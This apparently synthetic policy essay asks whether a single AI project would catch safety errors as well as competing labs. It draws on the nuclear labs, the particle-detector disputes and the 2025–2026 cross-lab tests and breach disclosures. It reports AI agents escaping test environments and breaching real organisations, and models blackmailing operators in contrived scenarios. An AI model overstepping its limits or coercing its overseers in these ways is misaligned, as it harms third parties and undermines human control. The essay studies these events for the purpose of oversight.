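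The two laboratories do well on three of the four conditions. Their staff can design nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone else in the country can do. Staff at each laboratory can see the other's secret work, and each laboratory can improve its reputation by finding a mistake made by its old rival. They do less well on the fourth condition, independence, because they compare their separate computer codes with data from the same past explosions and the same agency funds them both.

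*Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories*, a 2015 report from the US National Academies, judged that the two laboratories reviewed each other's nuclear designs well. Its greater concern was that they had gone many years without competing to design a weapon and build a prototype, since reviewers who never design anything may lose the skill they need to review well. Because of secrecy, outsiders can't count the mistakes that the reviews have caught or missed.

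### Two detectors on one accelerator

CERN built its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, with two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS. A separate collaboration of thousands of scientists runs each one. The detectors use different magnets and instruments, and the collaborations normally keep their results from each other until they are ready to announce them. In July 2012 both collaborations reported a new particle of almost the same mass, the Higgs boson. Because the detectors were so different, it was very unlikely that the same error had produced both results.

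Two teams can still be wrong together. In December 2015 both saw slightly more pairs of photons at one energy than expected, which might have come from another new particle. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about the excess, but within eight months it had disappeared as more data came in, which showed that it had been a coincidence.

A more serious disagreement concerns the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. In 2022 the CDF collaboration at Fermilab reported that the particle was heavier than predicted by the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics. If CDF was right, the theory was incomplete. Fermilab had shut down CDF's accelerator in 2011, so nobody could repeat the measurement there. The table gives masses in millions of electronvolts (MeV).

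| Source | Mass | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Model prediction that CDF used | 80,357 | 6 |
| CDF, 2022 | 80,433.5 | 9.4 |
| ATLAS, 2024 | 80,366.5 | 15.9 |
| CMS, 2024 | 80,360.2 | 9.9 |

CDF's result was about seven standard deviations above the prediction. CMS's was almost as precise and agreed with the theory. The two measurements differ by 73.3 MeV, and if their errors are independent, the uncertainty in that difference is

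√(9.4² + 9.9²) = 13.7 MeV

They are therefore about 5.4 standard deviations apart, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million times. At least one almost certainly contains an error that its stated uncertainty does not cover.

CMS had a strong motive to make the measurement, because either answer would be important, and it had its own data from more than 100 million W bosons. Both collaborations added a hidden number to their results until they had settled their methods, so nobody could steer the analysis towards a preferred answer. They were not fully independent, because all these experiments use similar models of how a proton's momentum is divided among the particles inside it. Before CMS reported its result, physicists from several experiments recalculated the older measurements with the same proton models, and CDF still disagreed with the rest.

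The CMS result shows that something is wrong without identifying the mistake, and it took more than two years to arrive. The delay did no harm in particle physics, but AI developers might have much less time to catch a mistaken safety claim before it causes harm.

Rivalry between institutions also mattered less than the story suggests, because Fermilab is a major member of the CMS collaboration. The check worked because a second group had its own detector and data and was free to publish an unwelcome result.

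### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

AI companies have tried something similar once on a significant scale. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. They used paid developer APIs, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results on 27 August.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and found o3 about as well aligned as its own Claude models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their operators in contrived situations, and all except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

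OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflicted, but they were easier than o3 and o4-mini to trick into breaking their rules. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more false claims.

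Few organisations could match the testers' competence, but they had poor access to the models. They examined models already on sale, and OpenAI's interface did not show a model's full reasoning. Each company also knew its own models better than its rival's, so both warned against exact comparisons. It is unclear how many of the problems each model's developer already knew about.

The access also depended on goodwill. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial use of Claude, but said it would still allow safety tests.

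### Who discovered the breaches of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it during a cybersecurity test, and announced this the next day. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

Anthropic then began reviewing 141,006 of its own past test runs on 23 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. These runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the access.

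Anthropic missed its earliest breach for about three months, and searched its old records because a competitor had admitted to a breach. This is the best evidence from AI development that having several developers exposes mistakes. A unified project might also have searched its old records after a breach, but it would not have had another developer's failure as a warning.

On 27 July, Anthropic told its testing contractor, Irregular, what it had found. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular notified it two days later of a breach involving OpenAI's models. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Irregular also told Google in late July about breaches in May. The dates suggest that Anthropic's review led to the other discoveries, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the company reviewed its logs after working on the issue with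 a customer.

| Whose models, and where | Who ran the test environment | How the developer found out | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, at Hugging Face | OpenAI | It traced an intrusion that Hugging Face had disclosed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's, at three organisations | Irregular | It reviewed old test runs | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's, at a website | Irregular | Irregular told it | OpenAI |
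| Meta's, at one company | Irregular | Not public | The press, then Meta |
| Google's, at three companies | Irregular | Irregular told it | Google, after questions from the press |
| OpenAI's and another lab's, outside a test's limits | UK AI Security Institute | The institute told OpenAI | The institute and OpenAI |

No lab found another lab's breach directly. They could not have done, because they do not see one another's test records.

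The UK institute caught its problem much faster than Irregular or Anthropic did. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the tests began, and it contained the activity within about an hour. It counted 19 cases of models going beyond the test's limits, two of them involving an OpenAI model. ComplexDiscovery reports that the institute found no resulting real-world harm and no escape from its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it runs models. The activity may have been easier to spot than a breach in one run out of thousands, but the institute, a government body, still caught a problem in its own tests without being alerted by a rival.

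### One contractor and four customers

Press accounts disagree about how many of the breaches involved Irregular. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reported in August that the firm's test environment was involved in every incident revealed by then. OpenAI contradicts this in its own account, which separates the Hugging Face breach from two incidents in outside testing, one involving Irregular and the other at the UK institute.

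Anthropic links all three of its incidents to Irregular's environment. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement carried by The News, and *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) reports the same cause for Google's incidents. Irregular was therefore involved in breaches by four developers' models, but not in the most serious breach.

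Irregular and Anthropic still differ on how many test scenarios were involved. Irregular attributes the problem to a single scenario and says that every later disclosure concerned the issue that a customer first made public on 30 July. Anthropic describes three different scenarios. Irregular's post deals mainly with the one that affected several customers, which may explain part of the difference.

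The four labs had hired an outside company partly to get an independent view of their models. Because they all hired the same one, its mistake of leaving tests connected to the internet exposed all of them. This was a common-cause failure among competitors that had never merged. Different contractors would probably not have made the same mistake at the same time. But a shared contractor could warn its other customers within days of hearing from Anthropic, which would have been harder for four separate contractors.

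Irregular was less forthcoming with the public. It says it timed its post to follow its customers' own statements. The Record points out that the post gave no total for the incidents, and that Irregular had earlier declined to say whether there were any beyond those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Irregular had already told Google about three more. A contractor that keeps its clients' secrets may be good at checking for errors on their behalf but do little to help everyone else.

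### Do competitors hide what they find?

A company that admits to a safety failure may lose customers to a rival that hasn't. Google said it decided not to publish its incidents because they had caused no damage. It had informed the affected companies and federal authorities, but confirmed the breaches only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. According to Fortune (2026), Meta likewise confirmed its incident after The Information reported it.

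The record is mixed. Anthropic published the breaches it found in its own test runs, and OpenAI published the one that Irregular had reported to it. Anthropic praised OpenAI for disclosing the Hugging Face attack and urged other labs to review their own tests, but it also listed several ways its own incidents were less alarming than OpenAI's. Competition may lead labs to disclose more, but it can also bias how they describe what happened.

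Labs also disagree with outside reviewers about what the reviewers may publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over reviewers' findings to protect trade secrets. METR is a non-profit that assesses the most capable models. OpenAI had let METR and another group, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack.

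In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, says the company told him it was for communicating with METR. Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who was also fired, had led the joint paper on reading models' reasoning. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three warned in a letter that the firings had already had a chilling effect on their colleagues.

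A unified project would have no competitor to benefit from its bad news, but it could still hide failures out of embarrassment, to protect its budget or for national security. NASA's booster managers had no rival when they failed to pass on the argument about the cold O-rings. Competition also explains only part of the present labs' secrecy, since they have lawsuits to fear too. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can compel a company to produce records that no competitor would see, but it might have more trouble getting such records from a secret government project.

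### Outside evaluators inside the labs

One answer to the problem of access is to embed outside evaluators in the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

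In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the broadest arrangement at Anthropic with one of OpenAI's.

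| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk staff, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff, and others once OpenAI knows |
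| Publishing | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can redact confidential information, and must confirm anything Apollo learned only from staff and cannot establish independently |

OpenAI gave the other groups narrower tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi welcomes the work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

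Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports an objection from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen such arrangements, for which no standards exist yet. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly what limited its work, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. That right at least lets readers tell whether the evaluators found no problems or were unable to look for them.

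Limited independence is the main weakness of the evaluators at both companies. Anthropic requires that its evaluators own no shares in it and do not depend on it financially or operationally, but both labs still choose who examines them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank does not pick its examiners or negotiate what they may read.

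The same few groups also work for several labs. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if its methods cannot detect a fault, it could miss that fault at both.

It is too early to say whether embedded evaluators find much. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Even METR's arrangement at Anthropic, which gives it a right to publish, gives it no power to stop a training run.

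### Which checks would survive a merger

Merging the labs would remove the competitor that can test a frontier model with equal skill. It would also end warnings like the one that led Anthropic to search its records. Competition has helped outside evaluators gain access, because Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's, and critics can now compare what the two companies allow. If a unified project restricted METR's access, METR could not point to a better arrangement elsewhere or study another frontier developer.

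Some checks do not need a second developer. Hugging Face would have noticed an intrusion whoever had caused it. If a unified project sold access to its models, outsiders could also repeat most of the 2025 tests on them, though they would find it harder to keep up their skills without training such systems themselves.

Government institutes could still check the project, and a treaty could give them more access than companies now grant by invitation. But a government's stake in the project might compromise its institute's independence. Under MacAskill's plan, for example, the United Kingdom would be a founding member and part owner of the project its AI Security Institute was checking. Institutes in countries outside the project would be more independent, but the project would have more reason to keep secrets from them.

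Rival laboratories inside the project could have an important advantage over rival companies in catching errors, because they could inspect each other's work. Livermore's scientists can study Los Alamos's designs, whereas Anthropic cannot examine OpenAI's training records. A unified project could give two laboratories full access to each other's work, separate computing power to repeat important experiments, and the right to report disagreements to somebody outside the project.

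The government would have to keep paying for both. In 1995 a task force under Robert Galvin, who had run Motorola, recommended moving Livermore's weapons design work to Los Alamos. President Clinton kept weapons work at both laboratories because he had decided that both were essential to confidence in the weapons now that the country had stopped testing them.

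## Whether bureaucracy would slow a single project, and whether slower is safer

Running two laboratories, waiting for an independent safety authority and letting outsiders repeat experiments all take time. Critics count slowness among a unified project's faults, but many of its supporters want AI development to slow down. Whether bureaucracy would slow the project is a separate question from whether a slower project would make anyone safer.

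### Would one project be slower?

Researchers in a government project would probably need more permissions than researchers in a company. If an experiment takes ten days and approval takes five, each round of research takes 50 per cent longer. Secrecy causes further delay when it prevents one team from learning that another has already solved its problem.

An international project would also have to wait for governments to agree. MacAskill's plan has nine founding members, and major decisions need the consent of at least six. Suppose each member has an independent 80 per cent chance of supporting a proposal. At least six would support it 91 per cent of the time, but all nine would do so only 13 per cent of the time, so giving every founder a veto would cause far more deadlock. Deadlock can be cautious if the project needs a vote to deploy a system, but if it needs a vote to stop training,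 training continues until members agree.

Pooling resources should speed up the work, because one project could combine several companies' chips and researchers and avoid duplicating experiments. The Manhattan Project shows that a state monopoly can move quickly when its work is urgent and well funded.

Commenters on Hadshar and Davidson's essay disagreed about whether centralising would speed up or slow down AGI development. One argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire, which data to collect and how to debug a training run, so a badly run organisation with ten times the budget might make much less progress than a well-run one. This commenter thought a single project would probably be managed less well than the best of several competing companies, and had a gut feeling that merging everything tomorrow would slow progress. One of the essay's authors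 tentatively agreed, but could imagine changing their mind if the project had a lot more computing power. Another participant guessed that centralising would speed up progress despite the bureaucracy.

The point about management has a statistical basis. Suppose labs' efficiency is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the average. The best of four labs will typically be about 21 per cent more efficient than average, while a single project can expect only to be average. But more computing power could make up for this. If the speed of research is proportional to efficiency times computing power to the power a, a project with k times the leading lab's computing power falls behind that lab only if its relative efficiency is below

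k^(−a)

With four times the computing power, the project could be half as efficient and still keep up if *a* is 0.5, but only 24 per cent less efficient if *a* is 0.2. An average project would be about 17 per cent less efficient than the best of four labs, so it would be faster in both cases unless bureaucracy reduced its efficiency past these limits. Nobody knows the true value of *a*, which would be low if good ideas were scarcer than chips.

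### Would slower be safer?

Suppose a project needs three years to build a dangerously capable system and five years to learn how to make such a system safe, and can do both at once.

| Pace of work | Dangerous capability | Adequate safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Year 3 | Year 5 | Safety two years late |
| Everything at half speed | Year 6 | Year 10 | Safety four years late |
| Only capability at half speed | Year 6 | Year 5 | Safety one year early |

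Halving the speed of all the work doubles the gap. Delay helps only if it falls mainly on capability work. For safety to be ready in time in this example, the factor by which delay lengthens capability work must be at least 1.67 times the factor for safety work (five divided by three). A project could aim for this by requiring permission for large training runs and exempting safety experiments.

General bureaucracy would do less harm if most safety research happened outside the project. It would not slow researchers at universities, for example, who could still finish their work in year five while the project took until year six. But they would need models to study, and the project would decide whether they got them.

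Now suppose an outside rival will have the same dangerous capability in year four. Neither kind of delay produces adequate safety in time. If everything runs at half speed, adequate safety comes six years after the rival's system. If only capability work does, it comes one year after. That is better than the original two-year gap but still too late, and the rival is now ahead. The project would have to finish its safety work sooner, perhaps by moving capability researchers to it, or persuade the rival to slow down too.

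### Friction and deliberate pauses

The timing of a delay can matter as much as its length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to deceive people significantly or act coherently in the world. He compares trying to solve alignment using those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, so an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

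Suppose a project working at full speed would build a dangerous system in three years, but its safety work takes five. Researchers can do the first three years of safety work at any time, but the last two require a model two-thirds of the way to the dangerous system. If the project does capability work at half speed throughout, it has that model after four years and finishes the safety work after six, just as the dangerous system arrives. If it instead works at full speed for two years and then stops capability work for three, the dangerous system still arrives after six years, but the safety work is finished after five, leaving a year to spare.

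Nobody can time bureaucratic friction like this. It slows harmless early work and may also slow the response to a warning.

A unified project might be able to pause more easily than competing companies could. A commenter on the Forethought essay argued that if the project's researchers saw early signs of scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims, they could investigate before going further. The commenter thought regulated companies might manage the same, but with much more difficulty, because most technical experts would stay at the companies rather than join their regulator.

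Hadshar and Davidson warned that a project founded to beat China could be politically hard to stop, so it might lose this advantage. The founders could make pausing easier by agreeing in advance which test results would trigger a pause, and by giving the decision to someone not responsible for the schedule.

### The attempt to slow down together

Amodei wants to gain time without merging the labs. In September, he proposed that each company allow embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards together because passing laws takes time.

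Competitors who agree to limit their progress may break American antitrust law. Nicholas Felstead warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of the law could deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety tests. He returned to the problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026), after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause.

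Amodei suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

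On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also called xAI) in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages, and rely entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also argue that his request for a waiver shows the companies knew about the legal risk.

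The plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), but not to a company slowing down by itself. They also do not oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

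Several lawyers also distinguish cooperating on safety from agreeing to slow down. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and sharing information about threats lawful, because courts weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. Former senior antitrust officials Álvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Kanter agree that companies need no exemption to cooperate on safety. But Vinson & Elkins thinks an agreement to slow innovation is much harder to defend, since it resembles rivals agreeing to produce less. The labs can therefore probably test one another's models without a waiver, but would take a serious legal risk by agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

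AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption than the waiver in Amodei's essay, one that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) also oppose the exemption in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they suggest another way to organise safety talks. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown itself, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

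The White House accord encouraged the companies to work together but gave them no immunity. On 19 November, Legal 500 reported that the San Francisco judge had not yet decided the question.

### What the companies did alone

A company can pause on its own without a waiver. In late September OpenAI announced that it was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment, Fortune reports.

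On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable, though it exempted safety work. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of its engineers had moved from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. These measures slow capability work more than safety work, which is the kind of delay that helped in the example.

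Outsiders cannot easily verify the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, says that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start, and that it kept releasing new products. The post still says Anthropic probably postponed something, because the company had already disclosed the delay to investors in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

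Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports much smaller effects from the AI Futures Project's modelling. The table gives median estimates, including one for a longer waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to require.

| Measure | Estimated delay to AI progress |
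|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

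Delaying one training run has little effect because the company's other research continues, but a waiting period applies to every new model. Lifland considers the estimates for the longest wait highly uncertain. They are also based on the generous assumption that the wait would cover even small improvements.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a delay can erase much of a company's lead without postponing the danger by much. At least one of Anthropic's competitors kept going when it stopped. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

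### Could coordination replace a merger?

Suppose the leading American lab will reach a dangerous capability in 36 months, another American lab in 39 and a Chinese developer in 45.

| Who stops for a year | First dangerous system | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 36 | None |
| The leading lab | Month 39 | 3 months |
| Both American labs | Month 45 | 9 months |
| All three developers | Month 48 | 12 months |

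A year's pause would gain the same nine months whether the two American labs merged or both kept an agreement to pause. The pause would be easier to enforce in a merged project, because one management could order it. Under an agreement, each lab would be tempted to cheat, as the racing model predicts, so outsiders would have to check compliance. A merger, like an agreement, would need legal permission, because antitrust law restricts both.

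The companies may mean different things by slowing down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk, after endorsing Amodei's essay, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The companies could then still use their most capable systems internally to build more capable ones.

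China limits what either a merger or an American agreement could gain. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, while Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. If Lifland is right, a unified American project would need China's cooperation as much as separate labs would. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But according to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

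Legislation could bind every American developer without a merger or a private agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would cover risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. It would include a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. By Lifland's estimates, the initial period would gain about two to five months. If the gap between capability and safety were two years, as in the example, those months would close between a twelfth and a fifth of the gap.

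Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal the same day. They want shared limits on how far an AI's intelligence may exceed people's, and those limits would rise as labs proved their safeguards. They did not explain who would enforce the limits.

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Congress had passed no new law by 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Slow government delayed the precautions while the labs' models kept improving. A law might also be easy to evade. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could write rules for risk reports that an unwilling company couldn't easily game.

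### Would coordination make the labs more alike?

Whether rules that slow AI development also narrow safety research depends on what they require. A waiting period or a cap on computing power limits how fast labs may go without restricting which safety methods they use. If labs must first prove that a system is safe, someone has to decide what counts as proof, and labs would have a reason to concentrate on the methods that person accepts. Amodei prefers to block models above capability thresholds set by an agency unless they have adequate safeguards. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

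OpenAI's plan would influence methods more directly. Its first test would be monitoring, or whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. A lab with a promising method that did not depend on monitoring might have to put it aside to pass. OpenAI also suggests measuring intelligence by perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that labs calculate this differently, so they would probably have to standardise their measurements before sharing a limit.

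Regulation could also reduce variety by discouraging small developers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, says Amodei's plan would impose fixed costs that large labs can absorb but makers of small specialised models cannot. The objection is weaker if the rules apply only to frontier developers, though a newcomer with an unusual approach would still face those costs once it tried to train a frontier model.

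Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, according to Freedom Bunker. If every lab had to pass one agency's test, a mistake in that test could let every lab's flawed systems through. But unlike the director of a unified project, the agency would not decide what each lab researched. A lab that distrusted the test could keep working on a different method and publish evidence that the test was wrong.
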